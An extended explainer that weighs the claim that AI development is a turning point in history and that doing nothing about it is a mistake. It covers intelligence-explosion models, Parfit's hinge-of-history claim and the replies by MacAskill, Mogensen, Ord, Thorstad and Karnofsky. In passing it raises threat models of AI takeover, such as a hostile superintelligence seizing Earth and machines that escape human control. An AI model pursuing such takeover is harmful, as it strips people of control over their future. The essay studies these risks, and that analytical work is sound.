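# The argument that AI development is a turning point in human history and that passivity about it is a mistake

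## What the claim says and what it would take to establish it

Many researchers, executives and philosophers argue that artificial intelligence is a turning point for humanity. On this view, what people do about AI in the coming years will shape most of what follows, and doing nothing is also a choice, probably a bad one. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a short version of the argument in a post on X on 22 November 2026, which TheWrap reported: "Superintelligence is arriving. How humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence" for the world people end up living in. Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

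The argument contains two claims. The turning-point claim is that what happens with AI in the coming years or decades will largely determine humanity's long-run future. The passivity claim is that doing nothing about AI is a choice with consequences, and usually a mistaken one. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, for instance by thinking that governments are wrong to neglect AI even though nothing permanent is at stake.

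### Good, Vinge and the intelligence explosion

Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early arguments about AI risk.

The mechanism behind most later versions of the argument came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

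A second paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, often dated to 1965), made the idea famous. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition.

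The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" for the event in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), though John von Neumann had used the word earlier. Vinge meant a point where existing models of the world stop working because greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Good had thought the machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century, and it wasn't. Vinge said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still a few years away. A missed date shows that the forecaster got the timing wrong, but it is only weak evidence about whether the mechanism works.

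The current definition is more precise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, that workforce builds better AI systems, and these enlarge the workforce again. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper.

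Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast new advances get harder to find. Chan and colleagues represent this with a number, r, the returns to research effort, for a situation in which AI systems already do all the research. Progress fades if r is below 1, holds its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At such values, if nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

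The argument depends heavily on the condition "if nothing else got in the way". Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. If experiments need proportionally more of it as frontier models grow, the limited data they have imply that software advances alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs, which can take three months or more, may also set a limit that extra researchers cannot remove.

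### Four steps

Wang's sentence runs together four steps that need different kinds of support:

1. AI may soon reach or pass human ability in most intellectual work (capability).
2. How that happens would fix the long-run future (permanence).
3. Choices that people make now can change the outcome (influence).
4. So doing nothing is a mistake (passivity).

Evidence of AI capability has grown quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. On 20 November 2026 one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran several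 proof-checking programs over the 17 million lines of code and found every step valid. Mathematicians are still checking a rival draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so the problem may not have been beyond human reach. Williams also acknowledges that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

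The same proof is an example of capability without permanence. Generations of leading mathematicians had failed to find one, yet according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems that surpass humans in every domain might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. But a slow change can still be permanent. Showing that a change is permanent requires a reason why later generations could not undo it.

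Writers offer two such reasons. One is existential risk, the risk of human extinction, which is irreversible, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The other is lock-in, in which values or institutions become so stable that later generations cannot change them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), observe that constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries partly because people can store and copy the texts unchanged. Advanced AI might allow commitments that bind indefinitely, and a world government without rival states could keep its constitution for an extremely long time. These arguments concern what technology could make possible, and no precedent comes close to testing them.

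Permanence does not strictly depend on capability, either. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, one with unusually wide use and much room for improvement. It defines the far future as everything after a surprisingly distant date, such as a hundred years from now. One of its examples is a totalitarian regime that AI helps keep in power. Such a regime might need only good surveillance and obedient machines, which are well short of superintelligence.

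An event can be decisive even if nobody can influence it. If astronomers discovered a very large asteroid a week before impact, that week would settle humanity's future, but no decision made in it would matter. Good came to see AI similarly. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he wrote that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Vinge was nearly as gloomy about prevention, because he thought progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat. But he held that people are "the initiators", free to set the starting conditions even if they cannot stop what follows. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang insisted in a follow-up post that the path "is not inevitable". It is also possible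 that people can influence the outcome for a while and then lose that ability. Chan and colleagues think governments must therefore prepare in advance, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

Even if present choices matter, doing nothing is a mistake only if someone can tell which action would help. Vinge compared the situation to an avalanche, which a small push can start, but admitted that the right push may not be clear. Good's change of mind illustrates the difficulty. His 1966 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", but in the 1998 note he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". His two views call for opposite actions, although his account of what such a machine could do had hardly changed. To establish that passivity is a mistake, then, someone has to name an action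 that is open to a particular person or body and show that it is probably better than waiting.

The case for acting doesn't require certainty. If someone gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. That is too low to say confidently that this is the turning point, but people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Whether to act then depends on how large the possible loss is and how burdensome the precaution would be. Chan and colleagues largely argue this way. They grant that the severe outcomes are uncertain and ask, among other things, that companies report on the automation of their research to governments and outside auditors, which would be useful even without an intelligence explosion.

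### Who is being passive

"Doing nothing" means different things for a government, a company and a private person, and the steps in the argument can hold for one and fail for another.

A government is passive when it does not legislate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen without anyone deciding on it. Information systems that compete for attention make short, emotionally intense issues look more urgent than slow structural ones, and preventive institutions lose the people who can think decades ahead. The paper concerns governments around 2049, after AI has matched human ability, so it is at most suggestive about parliaments today. But Müller, in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suspects that people who work in ethics and policy overestimate the threats from a new technology and underestimate how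 far existing rules, such as product liability, already reach. A state with no AI statute still has other laws that can apply to AI. However, Müller was writing before recent AI systems existed, and product liability offers little help against a harm that leaves no one to sue.

A developer is passive when it follows the default path, the course AI development takes if nobody makes a special effort to change it. A company can train and release models as fast as it can and still be passive, because it lets competition set the direction. Wang urged the whole industry to leave the "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* remarked that he did not say whether Meta's own approach is part of it.

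A private person is passive when she doesn't follow the subject, press her representatives or let it affect her choice of work. The influence step is weakest here, because humanity as a whole may be able to change the outcome while almost no single person can. Even if humanity's passivity is a mistake, it takes a separate argument to show that an individual's is too.

### Why the claim does not need longtermism

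The turning-point claim often appears together with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go. Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to care whether a change is permanent. Rejecting longtermism does not remove the case for urgency about AI, though critics of longtermism sometimes conclude that it does.

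About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance that AI kills all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Longtermists are also not the only people who describe the coming years as decisive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 letter that the rest of the decade "seems likely to be the decisive period" for the technology's path, including whether superintelligence gives individuals more power over their lives or replaces large parts of society (reprinted in SV Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta*, 2025). He was also promoting his company's product. In autumn 2026, Telling the Future, a newsletter from outside the industry, also called the moment a dangerous one in human history, though it expressed more worry about the next few years than about the ultimate fate of the human race.

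The moral starting point affects what people should do. Someone who counts only the living will give great weight to medical cures that AI might bring forward by years or decades, because many people alive now would otherwise die before those cures arrived. Someone who counts all future generations can more easily accept a delay that makes a permanent disaster less likely. Both may agree that AI development is a turning point but disagree about whether it is negligent to delay it or to hurry it.

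### Where the steps meet their tests

The philosophical dispute starts with permanence and influence. Derek Parfit claimed that people now live at the hinge of history, a period whose choices matter more than those of any other. This raises the question of how any generation could know this about itself. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to answer it for the present century by tying permanence to forecasts of capability. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, gives dates for the capability step, so events can count against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse address influence by listing decisions that they think cannot wait for better information.

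The claim that passivity is a mistake is hardest to defend when people agree that the stakes are enormous but disagree about what to do. Nick Bostrom stresses the harm of delaying superintelligence, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt the work, so each side sees the other's course as the fatal one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute an earlier step in the argument. They regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly, which would leave societies time to adapt and correct mistakes. The appeals made from inside the AI companies in 2026 test whether people can influence AI's development when they are in a position to change its default path themselves, which is where their influence should be greatest.

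We now know what happened after two older warnings, one about the atomic bomb and one about population growth, so we can use them to check how well people judge a turning point while they are living through it. The last test of the claim that passivity is a mistake is the person who stays out of the matter altogether, because she may accept every other step of the argument and still ask what it requires of her.

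## Parfit's claim that we live at the hinge of history, and the dispute over it

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit made the claim three times over about thirty years, in increasingly bold terms. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history". He argued that science and technology had changed the world faster than ever before and would soon give people the power to transform themselves and their successors. If people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015 he extended the claim from human history to the universe. He said that there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, so if humanity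 ends itself, nobody else may ever start a civilisation that lasts for billions of years.

Parfit gave almost no reasons for his claim. In the talk he mentioned that a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and that the danger would fall once people settled other planets. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, looked for better reasons and ended up doubting the claim. He found two worldviews that might lie behind it.

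One argument for Parfit's claim is the time of perils view, which takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity is passing through a period of unusually high extinction risk, which began with nuclear weapons and which engineered pathogens may soon make worse. Within a few centuries, people will either have become wise enough to manage such technologies or have spread to other planets. The argument requires the risk to be higher now than it will be later. A later century with even higher risk may matter more than this one, and if the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. For the view to guide action, people must also be able to reduce the risk.

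The other is the value lock-in view, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, an intelligence explosion, perhaps lasting only days or weeks, produces an AI powerful enough to shape the world to any goal. The future is then determined by the goals of whoever controls the AI, or by the AI's own goals if nobody does. Almost everything that matters in the history of the universe would therefore depend on a few decades close to now. Unlike people who come after a time of perils, who are safe and still free to choose, people who come after a lock-in cannot undo the choice already made.

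### Influentialness and the case for saving

Because "most important" is vague, MacAskill replaces it with "influentialness," which he defines as how much expected good someone can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Under this definition, the hinge claim is that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live.

Influence in this sense requires knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have redirected all of later history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but had little influence. A person can also be influential without acting. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they had said nothing. Influence also varies between people who live at the same time. MacAskill's example is a farmer in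 the Central African Republic, who lacks a rich donor's opportunities to protect the long-run future.

He chose this definition because it bears on whether altruists should spend their resources now or invest them for later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so a donor who waits two centuries would miss only a tiny part of the future they could affect. It therefore seems that a donor who cares about all future generations should save unless present opportunities are exceptionally good.

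The 17,000 figure overstates the advantage for some purposes, because the rest of the world grows richer too. MacAskill calculates that if the return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the donor's share of the economy rises only sevenfold in 200 years. That share is probably the better measure when people compete for influence, for instance over a constitution.

Later donors may also know more. Suppose a donor today has a 60% chance of picking the right project and a successor would have an 80% chance. If success is worth one unit, the donor should be willing to give up to 0.2 units to hand the decision over. Investing in this sense can be hard work, and it includes using one's time to increase the number of people who aim to help everyone impartially.

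### Whether the odds rule it out

MacAskill doubts the claim mainly because living at the hinge would be an extraordinary coincidence. He relies on Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people should reason, before considering any particular evidence, as if they were random draws from everybody who ever lives. For someone living in Scotland, for example, the prior probability of being among the country's hundred funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million.

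By the same rule, the odds that we live at the hinge are tiny. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. At only a billion people per century, that means 10,000 trillion people to come. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way at the same density, the number would reach a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential of them would be one in a million trillion, roughly the odds of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would be one in a hundred million.

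MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is not just unlikely but "fishy", like a shuffled deck that comes out in perfect order. Any particular order is equally unlikely, and far less likely than the hinge claim, but a perfect one should make us suspect that nobody shuffled the cards. Similarly, anyone who concludes that she lives at the most important moment ever should suspect her own reasoning. Present events are more salient than past or future ones, and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to overrate the danger. The Qin philosopher Li Si made a similar claim more than two thousand years ago, when he urged his ruler to crush the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

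Raising the probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance gives a factor of about three. MacAskill saw only informal arguments for the two worldviews, without data or extrapolated trends. That is less true now than in 2020. Chan and colleagues' estimates of the returns to AI research are at least an attempt at data, but they measure how fast AI improves, not how long the results would last.

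*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* fairly criticizes MacAskill's article for never stating how probable he finds the claim before and after weighing the evidence. In an earlier forum version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he put the probability, all things considered, between 0.1% and 1%, but admitted that the numbers felt "very made-up and very unstable".

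Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit called this age a hinge because humanity's survival is in doubt. MacAskill considers the claim that people today are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. That claim entails that humanity survives for a very long time, so anyone who knew it to be true could stop worrying about extinction this century.

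The natural repair is to say only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. But then the tiny prior disappears. Let N be the number of people still to come, counted in millions. If N is exactly n, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/n. Nobody knows N, so the prior has to average over the possibilities:

Pr(among the million most influential) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

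The probability to use is E(1/N), the average of 1/N, which can be much higher than 1/E(N), one divided by the average population. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there will be ten generations, counting this one, or a million. There is a 50% chance that the present generation is one of only ten, so the chance that it is the most influential is about one in 20. Using the average number of generations, about 500,000, would give odds of only one in 500,000.

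Mogensen's example starts from a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion (7,700 million) people is the last. This possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. The correction therefore raises MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion by at least thirteen orders of magnitude.

A probability of one in 77,000 is still low, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of more than 8,000. However, it is now low mostly because the question is about a million individuals, whereas Parfit was talking about a period. If there is a 10% chance that this generation is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential of this and all later generations, because there would be no later ones.

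This argument may seem open to an objection that a commenter on MacAskill's forum post made to a related one: nearly all of the probability comes from short futures, and if the future is long, the chance of being at the hinge is as small as before. But short futures count for more than this suggests. By MacAskill's definition, a last generation that could have prevented its own extinction had enormous influence and failed to use it, much like the silent acquaintance of Hitler. A last generation that could have done nothing had no influence, and a calculation based on population sizes cannot distinguish the two cases.

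The number of people who have already lived might restore some force to MacAskill's argument. There have been at least 100 billion, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is at most one in 100,000. Mogensen answers that only the comparison with future people matters for the choice between spending and saving, because nobody can send money to the dead. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them, so he can hardly use the number of past people to argue that this influence is improbable.

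Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, objected in the comments on the 2019 post that a uniform prior is the wrong starting point. Extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, so the chance that a given century is the decisive one should fall the further ahead that century lies. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n periods a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Our species has existed for some 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about one in 2,000. Ord prefers to count lives rather than centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century makes up a much larger part of human history than its length suggests, and the chance rises to about 5%. A variant of the rule gives 2.5%.

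MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives wrong answers for other superlatives. The first person ever born would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person of all time, even if she knew that billions would follow. In a population of three, the rule gives each person a chance of being the most influential, but those chances add up to only three quarters, although one of the three must be. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where one event rules out later ones, and that MacAskill's prior is too strong because it almost excludes extinction or lock-in next century whatever the evidence. But he conceded that his own rule, measured in centuries, gives odds of only about one in 2,000 that the decisive event would still lie ahead after all this time, a problem that MacAskill doesn't have. In the later article MacAskill dismissed Ord's proposal as a "red herring".

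Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that if humanity has a vast future, the surprising fact is that people alive today are so early in it. About a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. He also thinks it quite reasonable to expect, before considering any evidence about one's own position, that early times are risky, because a small population on one planet can die out in a way that a civilisation spread across many stars cannot. Anyone who refuses to believe in such coincidences should therefore doubt that she is early and conclude that the future is short or that she lives in a simulation, but neither conclusion shows that early people lack influence.

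I see no clear reason to prefer any one of these priors, because each depends on whether we count people, centuries, or events that can happen only once. The suspicion of bias remains, and it is a reason to check any argument for the hinge with unusual care, but it cannot lower the probability of the conclusion to one in a million trillion.

MacAskill also considers a more modest claim, that people today are among the most influential of the next thousand years. This claim is the relevant one for deciding whether to save resources for later, since hardly anyone can expect to pass them on for longer than that. He grants that it is much more plausible than the original claim, but objects that the arguments for the hinge usually support the next few centuries in general, without giving a reason to single out this century.

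### Whether later people will do better

His other argument, which doesn't depend on priors, is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge and opportunities. Both should keep growing, so future people will probably be more influential than we are.

MacAskill would much rather that an educated European with money to give away in 1600 had passed it down to later generations than tried to improve the far future himself. Such a man believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened humanity then as now, but he didn't know about them and couldn't have stopped them. He thought slavery natural and other religions contemptible, so his attempts to improve the far future might have done harm. MacAskill thinks the case for passing money down also holds, though less clearly, for donors in 1920 and 1970. Scientists developed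 the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, became a serious field only with Parfit's 1984 book. Discoveries of this size are surely still to come.

The recent cases are open to dispute. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that Turing and Good had already discussed the dangers of thinking machines, and that people in the early twentieth century feared engineered plagues. At that time, a small group of altruists could have founded fields of research, which is worth far more per person than enlarging an existing field by 1%.

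MacAskill grants two considerations in favor of the hinge claim. The first is that humanity lives on a single planet, where one disaster can reach everybody, almost anyone can contact almost anyone else at once, and a given sum is a relatively large share of all resources. The second is that humanity is growing at a rate that cannot last. Even at 2% a year, 10,000 years of growth would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. A period of fast growth moves quickly through the possible technologies, so it is more likely to reach a decisive one. He calls this argument from growth the strongest one for the hinge. But growth could continue for centuries, and people may remain mostly on Earth for thousands of years, so neither consideration singles out the people alive today. Rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

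Mogensen finds the trend itself puzzling. Earlier people shaped later ones, so it is unclear how later people could have more influence over history. He answers that MacAskill's definition of influentialness leaves out much of what earlier people did. If someone in 1600 improved the world by changing what later generations knew and wanted, that can count as investment, which does not add to influentialness.

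The dispute then depends on how to distinguish direct spending from investment, and Mogensen cannot find a clear way to do so. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment but shaping a society's lasting values as direct spending, and he leaves open how to classify money spent on recruiting altruists. Defining investment as giving up an immediate benefit for a distant one doesn't help, because longtermists aim at distant benefits in nearly everything they do. Nearly all their work would then count as investment, leaving them almost no choice to make between the two.

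Even a well-drawn trend line may not support saving. A donor has to compare what she can achieve by spending now with what she can achieve by investing now. Suppose the two have always been equal and have risen together since 1600. The history of direct spending would show a steady climb, yet spending and saving would be equally good today. MacAskill compares what our spending achieves with what earlier people's spending achieved, but he needs to compare spending with investing at each date. I think this is the most damaging of Mogensen's objections, since it applies even if MacAskill is right about the past.

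### Why a dangerous age is not enough

Most people assume that the more dangerous the present is, the more it matters to act. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this can be false, with a model that he takes over from Ord. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value comes after extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

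V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth as much as four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by fr. If it does get through, it gains this century, worth v, and the expected future beyond, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The action is therefore worth

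fr × v/r = fv

The risk r drops out because a higher risk has two effects that cancel exactly. A given fractional cut prevents more danger, but the future it saves is shorter. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it altogether would gain one century.

Thorstad tries several ways to escape this result. A reduction of one percentage point is worth less in a more dangerous world, where it might lower the risk from 20% to 19%, than in a safer one, where it might lower it from 2% to 1%. If each century is worth more than the last, the gains increase, but they increase most where the risk is low. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only about 0.56v when the risk is 20%.

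Half a century of human life is still an enormous amount, and Thorstad accepts that some work against extinction may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today. But the model undermines the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty.

To recover that claim, the risk has to fall later. Let the dangerous age last N centuries, after which the risk drops to a low level for good, and let S be the value of the safe future that follows. The value of cutting this century's risk becomes

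fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first term can never exceed v. The second can be huge, but it shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity has to survive every dangerous century to reach the safe ones. The table gives the value, in multiples of v, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century after the dangerous age | Dangerous age lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
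|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and she can expect a long life afterwards, she should try hard to survive it. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

Much therefore depends on why anyone should expect the risk to fall soon and by a large amount. Technology created the danger and will keep advancing, which on the face of it suggests that the risk will rise.

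Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad complains that they say little about how this would happen or how much safety it would bring. Greater unity among nations would help, but the risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. At least two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's population each, so uniting everyone would multiply the number of people such a country has to care about by less than seven. For any country with at least 5%, the number would grow by a factor of no more than twenty. Governments could also become more patient, but voters may reject any government much more patient than they are.

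Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that as societies grow richer, they should move workers and research into safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, the risk may rise for some centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but doubts that it fits the dangers in question. In the model, consumption drives the risk, but most people who fear for humanity blame new technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And the model's main result holds if societies divide their resources optimally, but each country would prefer that others pay for global safety.

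Sagan also expected that settling space would make humanity safe, as Elon Musk does. A second planet would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and the total existential risk at one in six, with most of it coming from human technology. A Mars colony would be little obstacle to a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. The distances between stars might give real protection, but settling other star systems is many millennia away.

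Thorstad leaves aside, as too large for his paper, the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous age, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), limits his doubts to arguments that do not appeal to AI. This omission matters because the AI argument connects the time of perils with the value lock-in view. If AI brought lasting safety within this century, N would be 1, and with a later risk of 0.01% the same modest cut would be worth 200 centuries. The astronomical case for acting now therefore depends largely on whether AI could make the world permanently safe, and on whether a world made safe that way would be worth having.

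### What follows about waiting

A high risk of extinction does not by itself make saving foolish. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of lasting another 200 years, and the expected growth of an investment over that time is still about 11,000-fold. Thorstad notes that a high risk does make saving less valuable, as it does other benefits to later people, because they may never live to enjoy them. The greater threat to the saver is that the best opportunities may expire, since money spent after a lock-in cannot change what was decided.

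Shlegeris also uses the argument from priors against those who favor saving and investing. If money compounds for centuries, an early investor has far more influence than nearly everyone who comes later, and the prior makes holding such a position seem as unlikely as living at the hinge. Someone who rejects the hinge claim for that reason cannot consistently recommend saving.

He distinguishes two kinds of waiting that MacAskill's definition combines. A person can build up general resources with no particular use in mind, perhaps for a very long time, or she can prepare for a specific event that may be a few decades away, such as the arrival of human-level AI. Ord has pointed out that someone who spends ten years on AI safety too early may find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem. This is a good reason to train researchers first and choose the projects later, but she has to do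 both before the event, and the more seriously she takes a forecast of it, the less time she can expect to have.

MacAskill did not recommend waiting forever. Knowledge will eventually grow more slowly, and each passing generation leaves less of the future to influence, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. His later work with Moorhouse, on decisions that cannot wait, is consistent with this.

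Neither side of the dispute supports simply putting off action. The argument for patience depends on compound interest, new recruits and better knowledge, so people have to save money, recruit others and do research in the meantime. A donor who invests her money until a better moment to give is following MacAskill's advice, but a government that postpones a law on AI without using the time to learn is not. The government also earns no returns from the delay that would let it do more later, as the donor can.

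## Karnofsky's case for the most important century

MacAskill granted that growth at today's pace cannot last, but he saw no reason why the decisive moment should fall in this century. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky tried to give one on his blog, Cold Takes. He was a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose researchers were studying when advanced AI might arrive.

In his summary of the argument, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky says that technology could eventually produce a stable civilisation that spans the galaxy and might be anything from a utopia to a dystopia. He thinks AI that automates research could bring that future about within decades instead of millennia, and that such AI will probably arrive this century. He acknowledges that this sounds too wild to believe, but replies that the present is already a wild time by historical standards.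 He concludes that people alive now may be able to affect vast numbers of later people if they can work out which actions would help, but that they aren't yet ready to do so.

### Why growth at today's pace has to end

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the United States. It then doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

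1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass and assuming every atom is hydrogen, the lightest kind. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support at least three economies the size of today's world economy.

Some readers objected that value doesn't have to use up matter, since people can keep inventing better things to do with the same atoms. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, answers with a deliberately absurd case. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy is a person who lives such seconds all year. At 2% growth a year, the economy would pass even that total in a little over 9,000 years. (He overstates the number of seconds in a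 year tenfold, but correcting this moves the date by only about a century.) He argues that a trend a couple of hundred years old is a poor reason to expect such growth, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible.

If Karnofsky is right, the economy can grow as fast as it does now for at most about 82 centuries, unless repeated collapses make room for new growth. According to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, it grew by less than 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history. The present pace could end in stagnation, collapse, or explosive growth that quickly reaches physical limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20 years.

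This calculation rules out only a future in which steady growth continues for ten thousand years. Growth could still fade over the next five centuries without any decisive event, so Karnofsky needs a reason to expect explosive growth soon if he is to single out this century.

### How growth can feed on itself

Karnofsky's reason comes from a theory of why growth sped up in the past. His example in *The Duplicator* starts with two people who live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units, enough for eight people. Good ideas are now harder to find, so each person's idea raises output by only 50%, but with eight people having ideas, output still rises to 8 × 1.5^8 ≈ 205 units. More ideas increase output, which supports more people, who then have more ideas.

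David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the loop into an equation. He gave a simple form of it in a comment on a sceptical essay, Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*:

g = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the world economy, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. B measures how strongly the economy's size feeds back into its growth. The economy grows at a constant rate if B is 0, and growth accelerates if B is above 0. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE.

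At that value, each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, equal to 1/(B × g). Starting from 2% growth, that is 1/(0.55 × 0.02), or about 90 years. Output can't become infinite, so Karnofsky takes such results to mean that growth would speed up until it hit some physical limit.

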